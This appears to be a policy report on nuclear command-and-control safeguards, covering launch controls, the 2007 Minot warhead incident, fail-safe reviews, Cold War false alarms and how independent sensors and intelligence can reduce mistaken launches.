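
*Predelegation.* Between 1956 and 1960 Eisenhower approved secret instructions that let senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack killed both the president and the vice president. But a commander who has lost contact with Washington may not know whether the president is dead or communications have failed. Commanders must also have the means to launch at all times, not just after an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the danger that rogue officers could use delegated authority to start a nuclear war. A frightened officer who wrongly believed that Washington had been destroyed could also start one.

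Each British prime minister writes "letters of last resort" to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, saying what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay sealed in a safe on board. The prime minister can reportedly order retaliation, forbid it, leave the choice to the commander or tell the submarine to join an ally. An enemy cannot know which option the prime minister chose, so even a letter that forbids retaliation may help to deter an attack. O'Brien suggests that American submarines could carry such letters.

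A letter of last resort keeps the choice with an elected leader, who can make it without a deadline. But the prime minister has to write it without knowing who will attack or why, and cannot change it once the attack has cut communications. The submarine's commander also has to establish, while submerged, that the government no longer exists. British submarines reportedly need no code from shore to fire, so the crew is the main protection against a mistaken or unauthorised launch.

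The Soviet conditions suggest a way to make delegation safer. A government could keep a commander's codes locked until sensors had recorded nuclear explosions on its territory and contact with every authorised leader had failed for several hours. Fixed-rule automation would restrict when the commander could launch, but the commander would still decide whether to do so. This would be tolerable only for weapons that could survive the delay, such as those on submarines at sea. An enemy could also keep the codes locked after a real attack by disabling the sensors or faking a message from a leader.

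## Can controls stop one person or one fault from causing a launch?

The more people a government allows to launch nuclear weapons, the more it depends on controls that stop any of them from acting alone. A person or component is a single point of failure if its error, breakdown or misuse is enough to cause a disaster. The American military has five main controls for removing such points, and their principles are public although the details are secret.

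### The five controls

The *two-person rule* requires two authorised people to act together at every sensitive step, such as opening a safe that holds launch codes or servicing a warhead. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers turn their keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

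*Permissive action links* are coded locks inside the weapons. A locked weapon will not arm until someone enters the right code, which the people who look after the weapon don't have. Missile submarines have similar locks, called coded control devices.

*Authentication* means checking that an order is genuine. Blair described a night during the Cold War when the Pentagon ordered the crew of a Montana launch centre to prepare to fire. Blair and a crewmate opened their safe, took out the launch keys and the codes for checking a launch order, and strapped themselves into their chairs. If a launch order had followed, they would have compared its code with their own before turning the keys.

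*Agreement between crews* extends the two-person rule to whole launch centres. A Minuteman launch normally needs crews in two separate centres, four officers in all, to turn their keys. Crews in neighbouring centres can also block a launch they think is unauthorised.

*Personnel screening* covers the people who handle the weapons or the codes. Under the Personnel Reliability Program, the military checks their health, conduct and finances, and commanders suspend anyone whose reliability is in doubt.

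| Control | Failure it blocks | Failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | One person acting alone | Two people who conspire or make the same mistake |
| Coded locks | Use by a thief, or by a crew without an order | Misuse by someone who has the code |
| Authentication | A forged order | A genuine order that rests on a false alarm |
| Agreement between crews | One rogue crew | A wrongful order with valid codes, sent to every crew |
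| Personnel screening | An unstable or compromised member of staff | A problem that nobody notices or reports |

### From the president to the missile crew

A launch order to the Minuteman force passes through several people, and the controls are much stronger at the last steps than at the first.

| Step | Who acts | Could one person or fault be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Teams at NORAD and STRATCOM | Not to launch, but one false signal that both teams believe could persuade the president |
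| Decision | The president | Yes, because nobody else has to agree |
| Proof of identity | The president and the Pentagon war room | Possibly, if someone had the president's card and could pass for the president |
| Writing and sending the order | Officers in the war room | Not if two-person control of the codes works |
| Checking the order | Two officers in each launch centre | No |
| Launch | Crews in two launch centres | No |

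A rogue officer in a launch centre would need a partner, a second crew and codes that none of them hold. The war room has fewer barriers, because its officers do hold the codes. Missile crews can check an order's code but have no way to tell whether the president gave the order. Officers at this level can also make serious mistakes. By Blair's account, STRATCOM once relayed a practice launch order as a real one.

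None of the five controls tests the president's judgement. The codes on the president's card show who is speaking, but not whether that person is calm, sober or well informed. Unlike the officer who turns a launch key, the president does not go through the Personnel Reliability Program.

Faulty equipment is also most dangerous near the top of the chain of command. A failed chip in a launch centre is very unlikely to produce a valid unlock code, but one in a warning system can produce a false warning of an attack. A president who believes the warning can give a valid order, which the crews would authenticate correctly and carry out.

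The controls are good at preventing any use of nuclear weapons that the president has not authorised, but unauthorised use is only part of the danger. Davis (2019), in *What do we want from the nuclear command and control system*, argued that the modernisation of American NC3 should also put more emphasis on avoiding "ill-informed or unwise employment". Requiring a second official's consent to a presidential launch order would extend the two-person rule to the president.

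### How four checks failed together

Several safeguards protect much better than one if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose four crews each check a weapon before it moves, and each skips the check one time in a hundred. If their lapses are independent, all four will skip it about once in 100 million movements. A single fault that defeats several safeguards at once, called a common-cause failure, makes this estimate far too optimistic.

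In a well-documented example from August 2007, the Air Force moved nuclear weapons without authorisation. It had planned to fly 12 cruise missiles without nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana, six under each wing of a B-52 bomber. Four groups should have checked the missiles before take-off: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the missiles to the aircraft, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew. None of them checked properly, and six of the missiles still had their nuclear warheads.

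The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traced the mistake to a late change of plan. Staff at Minot decided to send a different set of six missiles, whose parts were closer to their expiry dates. They changed the movement plan but not the crews' daily worksheets, so the worksheets still listed the original six missiles, which still had their warheads.

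Any of the four checks could have caught this, but the crews had got used to shortcuts:

- Armed and unarmed missiles look the same from outside, and the base stored them in the same building. Crews had once marked the unarmed ones with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones. By 2007 they used one sheet of paper.
- The first check should take about 45 minutes and finish before any other work begins. To save time, the tow crew hitched up the trailer while the first crew was still checking.
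- The Air Force no longer required crews to record serial numbers and sign for bomber weapons at each handover. It had kept that rule for the warheads of its land-based missiles.
- The checklists told crews to "verify" what was in each missile, and some did not think this meant looking.

The bomber's navigator inspected only the missiles under the right wing, which were unarmed, according to DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* reports that after the flight, the armed missiles sat unnoticed on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours. More than 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the warheads were missing, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee said at its hearing *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008).

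The crews at Minot shared a wrong worksheet, a belief that the missiles were unarmed and bad habits, so their checks were far from independent. The crew that found the warheads worked at Barksdale and followed the written procedure. Working at another base may have helped, because they had not picked up Minot's shortcuts. But the bomber also came from Barksdale, and its navigator had checked only one wing.

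Nobody came close to launching these missiles. Lt. Gen. Daniel Darnell told the senators that airmen had custody of the weapons throughout and that there was never any unsafe condition. The incident is good evidence of how human checks fail, but not of how likely an unauthorised launch is.

Launch controls that rely on two people or two systems can fail when both share the same flaw. Two officers who learned a procedure from the same faulty manual will probably make the same mistake, and neither will correct the other. Two command posts that run the same software may misread data in the same way. A main system and its backup can both contain a bad component from the same supplier.

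Congress addressed the last of these dangers in a 2017 law, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 492*. The law requires the Pentagon to evaluate weaknesses in the supply chains for nuclear weapons and NC3. The defense secretary can waive an evaluation after certifying to Congress that all known weaknesses would have minimal consequences. That test is odd because an evaluation is meant to find weaknesses that aren't yet known.

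An AI model could become another shared cause of error. If the warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM both relied on the same model, the president would learn little more from their agreement than from one report. An adviser whose software used that model might then seem to be a third independent source. Using models from different companies would help only partly, since developers often train them on similar data.

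The usual way to stop one mistake from defeating several safeguards is to make them differ, with separate suppliers and training, and staff who work from different documents. This costs more and makes maintenance harder, so organisations face steady pressure to standardise. A simple test is to ask, for any two safeguards, what single mistake would defeat both.

### What changed after 2007

The Air Force reacted quickly. It counted every nuclear weapon in its custody, inspected all its nuclear units and removed seven leaders from their posts, including a wing commander. It also temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties. Three investigations produced 132 recommendations, and by February 2008 the Air Force had carried out nearly a quarter of them.

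The Defense Science Board wanted crews to return to recording serial numbers and signing for the missiles at every handover. It also recommended that bases keep armed and unarmed missiles in separate buildings, and that a wing commander approve any movement out of the storage area. These measures address the particular errors at Minot, but the Board thought they would not be enough, because the errors resulted from years of declining attention to nuclear work.

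After the Cold War the Air Force had abolished Strategic Air Command, which ran its bombers and land-based missiles, and divided the work among commands with other priorities. The Pentagon had received credible reports of the decline for at least a decade but had done little that lasted. In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates appointed the Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management. Besides Minot, it cited a 2006 shipment of missile components to Taiwan, an error the military did not discover until March 2008. The Air Force later reunited its bombers and missiles under a new Global Strike Command.

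The Air Force also greatly increased inspections, which created new problems. Kristensen reported in *Defense Science Board* that when the board revisited the subject in 2011, it found progress but recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units. In 2014, allegations that Air Force and Navy personnel had cheated on nuclear-related exams led Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel to order two more reviews, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

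Cheating on exams undermines the two-person rule, which depends on each person knowing the job well enough to catch the other's mistakes. If both people in a launch centre passed with someone else's answers, one or both may be unable to check the other's work.

One of these reviews, an independent study for the Department of Defense (2014), found that the attention that followed Minot soon faded. Inspections were meant to support the mission, but the working rule had become "inspection is the mission." The reviewers blamed a drive for "micro-perfection" and a lack of senior leaders who were clearly responsible for the nuclear mission.

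The reviewers also criticized personnel screening. The Personnel Reliability Program is meant to help commanders judge whether their people are fit for duty, but the reviewers found that it had become a burdensome and largely administrative exercise. It was the complaint they heard most often from the forces. A commander who spends the day on medical paperwork has less time to notice that an officer is drinking too much or in trouble at home.

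A government can't make its weapons safer just by adding checks. At Minot, crews cut corners partly because the proper procedure was slow. A fifth check would have made it slower, and the crew responsible for it might have assumed that the first four had been carried out. A few checks that differ from one another, and that people have time to carry out, probably work better than a long list.

### Fail-safe reviews

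Inspections test whether people follow the rules, while a fail-safe review assesses whether the rules and equipment would prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use even if everyone followed the rules. The term "fail-safe" comes from engineering, and one of its first known uses in nuclear operations is in a 1958 Air Force memorandum, according to *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025). Under the memorandum's procedure, bombers could take off on warning but would not continue to their targets unless they received a specific instruction. If communications failed, they would turn back rather than attack.

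The United States is the only nuclear-armed state known to have carried out a comprehensive review of this kind, and has done so twice. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chartered the first, which ran from 1990 to 1992 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Sam Nunn, chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had pressed for it. Kirkpatrick's committee took briefings from outside experts, used "red teams" to look for weaknesses as an enemy would, and considered dissenting views.

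*Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) credits the committee with more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use. Very few of them are public. The best-documented result is the coded locks on missile submarines, which the Navy finished installing in 1996 or 1997, according to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). Before that, an American submarine crew did not need a code from outside to fire, so preventing an unauthorised launch depended on trusting the crew.

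The committee also studied devices that would destroy a missile after launch. Unlike most safeguards, these could still work after a president had given a valid order by mistake. But an enemy who learned the destruct signal could use it to disable a real retaliation, so the device would itself be a single point of failure. Little public information exists on what the committee recommended about these devices or whether the Pentagon acted on it.

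Congress ordered the second review, modelled on the first, in Section 1644 of the defence act for fiscal 2022. It required the Pentagon to arrange an independent study of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that assess an attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, one aim was to prevent "cyber-related and other risks" that could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent use.

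The reviewers finished in 2024, and none of their findings are public. Sources disagree about whether Congress has been briefed on them. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that the Pentagon had not yet briefed Congress, and noted that the Trump administration had made no public statement about the review. NTI's undated *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* says that Congress has had a briefing. NTI is probably right, since it worked with Congress to get the review and Berghofer was only assuming. The briefing may also have taken place after Berghofer wrote.

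The government has no obvious occasion to announce what it has done about the findings. The Biden administration announced the fail-safe review in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that there were no plans for a new posture review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*.

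AI has given campaigners a new argument for these reviews. Earlier reviewers could examine a lock or a radio on its own. In the September 2026 call for reviews that cover AI, Isabelle Williams of NTI points out that AI interacts across many systems and that commercial firms largely drive its development.

Congress said in a policy statement in the defence act for fiscal 2025 that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The statement mentions checking orders and requiring positive human action to carry out the president's decision. Reviewers could apply this standard by asking whether an AI tool weakens any of the five controls. For example, the two officers who are supposed to check each other might both accept the same software's answer.

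Timing would be a harder problem. The two American reviews came about thirty years apart, but the Pentagon's AI strategy calls for new models to reach the forces within thirty days of their public release, so a review of particular models would be out of date before it was finished. Reviewers would do better to examine the rules for approving and updating models, and someone would have to repeat the review every few years.

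### Whether a secret review can succeed

There are good reasons to keep the findings secret. A list of weaknesses in nuclear command would help an enemy, and officers may speak more openly to reviewers who will not publish what they hear. The first review also led to locks on submarines even though its findings were secret.

But outsiders can't tell what became of most of the other recommendations, and an administration that ignored the second review would face no public consequences. The ten years of neglected warnings before Minot suggest that this is a real danger. Publishing the review would not be enough to prevent it, since the Defense Science Board's 2008 report was public and attention still faded. A review's success probably depends more on whether someone with power over budgets keeps asking about each recommendation.

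NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* calls for Congress to monitor both the review and its results, which Congress could do behind closed doors. The regular reports required by law are a poor substitute because the officials who write them know the systems well but are judging their own work. Every two years, the head of STRATCOM and three other senior officials must assess the safety, security and reliability of the nuclear command system and the missiles, submarines and aircraft they are responsible for. Their reports go to the president and Congress and may be classified.

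The Pentagon could also publish how many recommendations it has received, accepted and completed, with a deadline for the rest. This would reveal no weaknesses. Similar figures were made public at the open Senate hearing on Minot, which covered how many recommendations the investigators had made and roughly how many the Air Force had carried out, although many details stayed classified.

Secrecy makes it harder for other countries to benefit from a fail-safe review. The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Three essential steps for reversing the slide to nuclear war* recommends these reviews partly because a state can carry one out without a treaty or verification and share as much as it likes. This makes a review easy to start, but a rival cannot tell whether it was thorough. Published results would also be hard to compare. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019) point out in *Synthesis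 Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* that states' NC3 systems differ technically and have no common performance standards.

Supporters have tried to spread the practice anyway. Since 2024 they have held workshops with experts from China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. In February 2026, 75 senior figures called on all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards. No other state has publicly committed to an independent review like the American one.

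France's published Defence Code sets out who is responsible for the safety and control of its nuclear weapons, and separates the people who secure the weapons from those who carry out an order to use them. The government also reports to parliament on these controls. Berghofer considers this proof that a state can describe its safeguards without giving away secrets. But most of the detailed mechanisms are still classified, and participants at a workshop on the French system saw no immediate need for an independent review, according to NTI (2026). France has not asked outsiders to test its rules. The United States has, but it has published almost nothing about what they found.

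## Can better sensors and intelligence fusion prevent false warnings?

A president who believes a false warning of attack can give a valid launch order, and none of the launch controls would stop it. Much of the public evidence on how such warnings arise comes from the late Cold War, because the US government has declassified many of its records from that time.

American officers evaluated possible missile launches every day. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 3,703 routine conference calls between command posts from January 1979 to June 1980, or nearly seven a day. Officers held another 147 calls because a detection might have threatened North America. Four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The last step, a missile attack conference,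 would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one.

### Four false alarms

| Alarm | Fault | What exposed it | Time taken | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data reached the live warning displays | Satellites and radars had detected no missiles | Under six minutes | A separate test centre |
| United States, 3 and 6 June 1980 | A faulty chip put false missile numbers into messages | The sensors had detected nothing, and command posts saw different numbers | 32 minutes to end the conference on 3 June | A new message format and error checks |
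| Soviet Union, 26 September 1983 | Sunlight on clouds probably looked like missile exhaust | An officer doubted an attack with five missiles, and radars detected nothing | Minutes | A second viewing angle and new software |
| Russia, 25 January 1995 | Radar crews did not expect a Norwegian research rocket | The rocket flew away from Russia | Several minutes | Better handling of launch notices |

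In 1979, test data on screens at NORAD showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, relayed Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account of the response. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC) noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally but had detected no launches. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes, probably because it counts up to NORAD's formal assessment.

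The alarm almost reached President Carter. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) quotes a memoir in which Robert Gates says that William Odom, a White House military aide, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles. Odom then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

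Accounts differ on how far the military's response went. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) adds that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown wrote to Carter within two weeks of the incident that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. He had access to the records, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

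According to the Archive's documents, NORAD was testing a new computer system with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the regular warning display. Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander, reported that four months of work had failed to reproduce the exact failure, and he could not tell whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Newspapers reported instead that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and many later accounts repeat this.

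Without knowing precisely how the accident had happened, NORAD ruled out a repeat by moving its testing to a separate site. This cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the false alarm, but the request failed for lack of funds.

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

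Early on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles from submarines, and many more 18 seconds later. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared and then showed 2,020 missiles from the Soviet Union. NORAD's screens got their data by another route and never showed any of these missiles, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

Officers decided within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Yet the threat assessment conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display. Hart and Goldwater explain that a Pentagon duty officer had called it partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling it also triggered routine precautions, including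 the takeoff of the Pacific Command's airborne command post after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

NORAD installed a software patch to catch the error if it happened again. It happened again on 6 June, but the patch missed it, and bomber crews started their engines a second time. The later repairs were more thorough. NORAD stopped using attack-style messages to test its lines, added error checks, and installed a screen that showed its officers what they were sending to everyone else. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer was now to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

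These repairs were sensible, but they could only prevent failures like those that had already happened. Four years later, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported that false events were still occurring.

*The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983.* The Soviet Union put Oko, its first system of warning satellites, into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). The satellites viewed the American missile fields from a low angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from the ground and clouds.

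In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out what probably went wrong. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and the missile field in Montana lined up so that high clouds could reflect sunlight toward the satellite. As different clouds caught the light, the computer reported one launch and then four more.

Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow that checked the satellite warnings. He judged the alarm false because he expected an American attack to begin with a massive strike, not five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars detected nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. Petrov could not have launched an attack himself. Several higher headquarters would have reviewed the alarm, and Soviet forces were probably organised to retaliate only after warheads had exploded.

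Petrov was right, but the same reasoning would have failed in 1979, when the false warning showed a huge attack. The Soviet repairs were technical and did not depend on an officer's intuition. The year after Petrov's false alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the missile fields from a second, very different angle. Sunlight could not create a reflection at both angles at once. Engineers also changed the software to filter out such reflections.

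In 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. To Russian radar crews, its early flight looked like that of a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within several minutes, radar tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks before, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The governments later revised how they handled such notices.

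A better sensor would have prevented only the Soviet alarm. The American sensors worked properly in 1979 and 1980, and the errors arose in the computers between the sensors and the officers. The Russian radar also worked properly in 1995, when it detected a real rocket.

### Two kinds of sensor

The United States checks infrared detections of missile launches against radar, a practice called dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect a missile's hot exhaust, but only during the first few minutes of flight, while the engines burn. Radar detects the missile or warhead itself by bouncing radio waves off it once it rises above the horizon.

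Combining warning satellites with radar helps because the two sensors make different mistakes. Sunlight on a cloud can look like missile exhaust to a satellite, but it does not produce a radar echo that moves like a missile. In 1960, according to the National Security Archive, an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. A warning satellite, had there been one, would have contradicted the report because it would have detected no exhaust.

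In October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a falling piece of an old rocket for a missile from a submarine. Odom, who received that call too, recalls in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The Air Force later replaced the radar with a newer one in California. A better sensor was a natural remedy in this case, although GAO warned that similar errors could recur because no system can cover every exception.

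A second sensor also makes it easier to decide how sensitive a satellite should be. A satellite sensitive enough to catch every launch will also react to fires, reflections and other sources of heat, but a less sensitive one may miss a missile. If a good radar can check its detections, engineers can leave the satellite sensitive and tolerate more false detections.

How the data reach people matters as much as how the sensors work. In 1980 the satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to four command posts: NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon and the Pentagon's backup in Maryland. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis. An officer at SAC could therefore compare the sensor data with NORAD's analysis, and a mismatch between them exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980. Data from the other radars went only to NORAD, so the other command posts could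 not check them.

The present system for combining the data is called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment. According to Saltini and colleagues, software matches satellite detections with radar tracks to filter out false alarms. The Congressional Research Service notes that the system also takes in data from sensors that detect nuclear explosions. These sensors could confirm whether an attack was real, but only if the president waited for the first warhead to land.

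Hart and Goldwater recommended another kind of independence, in which the officers who judge whether the country is under attack belong to a different command from those who would respond. An officer responsible for protecting bombers has good reason to react to a doubtful signal, and is therefore poorly placed to judge whether it is real.

Dual phenomenology has two serious limits. First, on Blair's timetable the radars detect nothing until at least ten minutes after launch, so the lack of a radar detection before then is no evidence that an alarm is false. Second, both types of sensor will detect a real rocket, whatever its purpose. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands during training. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that one of them seemed at first to be on a course that might end in Alaska,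 Canada or the tip of Oregon. The sensors had worked correctly, but officers still had to call a threat assessment conference.

### How much a second alarm is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why independence matters. Suppose the chance of an attack at any check is 1 in 100,000. Each of two sensors detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm once in every 1,000 checks when there is no attack. In a billion checks there would be 10,000 attacks. The table shows how many alarms would be real and how many false.

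| What the officers see | Alarms during attacks | False alarms | Chance that an attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor raises an alarm, and the other has not reported yet | 9,900 | About 1,000,000 | About 1% |
| Both raise an alarm, and their faults are independent | 9,801 | About 1,000 | About 91% |
| Both raise an alarm, but a tenth of false alarms strike both | 9,801 | About 100,800 | About 9% |

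The last column shows the share of alarms in each row that occur during attacks, calculated with Bayes' theorem. One alarm from an excellent sensor is still almost certainly false, because attacks are so much rarer than errors. A second, independent alarm makes a real attack much more likely. But if one false alarm in ten affects both sensors, most of that increase disappears, even though each sensor is as accurate as before.

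A sensor that detects nothing also provides evidence. If one sensor raises an alarm and the other has had time to see the missiles but detects nothing, the chance of an attack drops to about 1 in 10,000. Officers in 1979 and 1980 reasoned in much this way when they saw that satellites and radars had detected nothing.

In the same example, making both sensors ten times less prone to false alarms would raise the 9 percent to about 49 percent, if a tenth of the remaining false alarms still affected both. Keeping the same sensors but cutting the fraction of false alarms that affect both from a tenth to a hundredth would raise it nearly as much, to about 47 percent. This second improvement may need only separate computers, power supplies and software, while the first needs new satellites and radars.

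Nobody outside government knows the real numbers, and even those inside have to rely on judgement to estimate the chance of an attack. But shared faults are not a remote possibility, because two of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980 resulted from faults in NORAD's computers, which fed several command posts at once. Even in the table's best case, where the chance of an attack is 91 percent, a president who launched on every such warning would start a nuclear war by mistake about one time in eleven.

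### What other intelligence adds

Sensors can detect missiles, but not whether an enemy was preparing to fire them. Intelligence fusion combines sensor data with other evidence, such as whether submarines have left port in unusual numbers, bombers have scattered to other airfields, mobile missile launchers have left their bases or leaders have moved to shelters.

In the example, this evidence changes the starting estimate of the chance of an attack. Suppose analysts would notice preparations before nine out of ten attacks and would seldom see them when no attack was coming. If they look and find none, the chance of an attack after two independent alarms falls from 91 percent to about 50. If a tenth of false alarms affect both sensors, the chance falls from 9 percent to about 1.

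Analysts can do this without a learned model:

1. Before any crisis, they list the preparations that an attacker would probably make.
2. They use records of past exercises and crises to estimate how often each sign appears when no attack follows.
3. A duty team keeps the list up to date around the clock, so that the answer is ready before an alarm comes. Simple software can flag any entry that is too old.
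4. When an alarm comes, the team reports what it knows about the enemy's preparations separately from the sensor data, so that neither report influences the other.

Most of the work happens before the alarm, which helps because there may be only three minutes for assessment. The method also produces a list that a commander can read and question. For example, if the team reports no unusual submarine movements, the commander can ask when anyone last checked.

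Petrov did something similar in his head when he compared the five missiles with what he knew about American war plans. But other intelligence available to Soviet officers that autumn pointed towards a real attack. Relations with the West were tense, and Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, would be a cover for an invasion. An analyst who took those fears seriously might have found the satellite alarm more believable. An enemy planning a surprise attack would also try to hide its preparations, so failing to detect any can never rule out an attack.

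Each side's analysts may also mistake the other's precautions for preparations for an attack, as Soviet officers did with America's flying command posts. In 1980 reporters asked the Pentagon whether a false alarm could set off a chain reaction of alerts in this way. An official would not rule it out and could only hope that the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards. SAC's new rule about comparing two sources before alerting the bombers also reduced this risk by making unnecessary precautions less likely.

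### What the money for warning buys

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 included $3.5 billion for space-based missile warning and tracking, and assumed another $9.4 billion from the budget law that Congress passed in 2025, for a total of $12.9 billion. Spending on the ground radars is harder to separate because some also serve missile defence.

The satellite money pays for two generations of equipment. The Space Force now relies on satellites called SBIRS, which were first deployed in 2011. It is developing a replacement, Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared, with several satellites in high orbit over the equator, several in polar orbits and a new ground system. A former Air Force official described the replacement to Congress as a "bridge" to a much larger number of satellites in low and medium orbits.

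More satellites improve warning in several ways. Several can observe the same launch from different angles, an approach the Soviet Union adopted after 1983. Satellites closer to the Earth can follow a missile or glider after its engines stop, when it is much fainter. That would help with gliders, which ground radars detect late. An enemy would also have to destroy many satellites instead of a few to blind the system.

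But the satellites in a large fleet may all misread the same reflection if they carry the same sensor and software. One nuclear explosion in low orbit could also disable many satellites at once, and *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists the possible placing of nuclear weapons there among Russia's anti-satellite efforts. Keeping some satellites in high orbits and some of a different design would guard against both problems. Adding infrared satellites does not replace the radars, since the satellites all detect heat.

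Radars are improving too. Saltini and colleagues describe a mobile missile defence radar, delivered in May 2025, with new electronics that extend its range and sensitivity. It uses algorithms to tell warheads from other objects. A radar with longer range can confirm or contradict satellite warnings earlier, which would give the president more extra time to decide than a faster computer could. However, it cannot detect objects below the horizon, so its location matters as much as its power.

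Most of this spending is meant mainly to replace Space Force satellites that are wearing out, detect targets that are harder to see and guard against attacks on the satellites, rather than to prevent false alarms. The separate test centre that prevented a repeat of the 1979 false alarm cost $16 million, or roughly $60 million in today's money, which is less than half of one percent of the 2026 request for satellites. Spending a small share of the warning budget on looking for faults that the sensors and displays have in common would probably do more to prevent false alarms than buying one more satellite.

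### Launch notices, shared data and hotlines

No sensor can distinguish a research rocket or a training launch from an attack in the first minutes of flight, but the government launching it can announce it in advance. A 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia, originally the Soviet Union, to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests. The agreement is separate from New START and did not end with it. India and Pakistan have a similar agreement. More than 140 states have joined the Hague Code of Conduct, which calls for notice of missile tests and space launches, but China has not.

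A launch notice helps only if the officer on duty knows about it. The Norwegian case suggests some cheap improvements. Governments could require the warning centre to confirm that it has received each notice, show expected launches on the same display as detected ones, and send practice notices to test whether they reach the officers on duty. A notice still would not prove that a launch was harmless, because an attacker could announce a test as cover. Officers could therefore compare the notice with the number, place and time of the launches they detected, since notice of one rocket would not explain a hundred.

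Governments could also share what their sensors detect. Over the New Year of 2000, Russian officers joined American officers at a base in Colorado to watch missile-warning data, in case the change of date caused computer errors. Later that year the two governments agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would exchange data on launches, but it never opened.

Shared data would be most useful to a country with gaps in its own satellite coverage. If its radar detected an unexpected rocket, its officers could use the data to find out where the rocket came from and whether there were others. The data would be harder to trust in a crisis, when the country supplying it may be the one suspected of attacking. A government would be foolish to dismiss a warning from its own sensors because its rival's data showed no launch. It could still use the shared data to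 clear up the many harmless cases, and to learn in peacetime how well its own sensors perform.

Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1976 they agreed on special "NUCFLASH" messages for urgent nuclear incidents. A hotline would be most useful for explaining a mistake, such as an accidental missile launch. It is less useful for checking an alarm, because the other government would deny an attack whether or not it had launched one.

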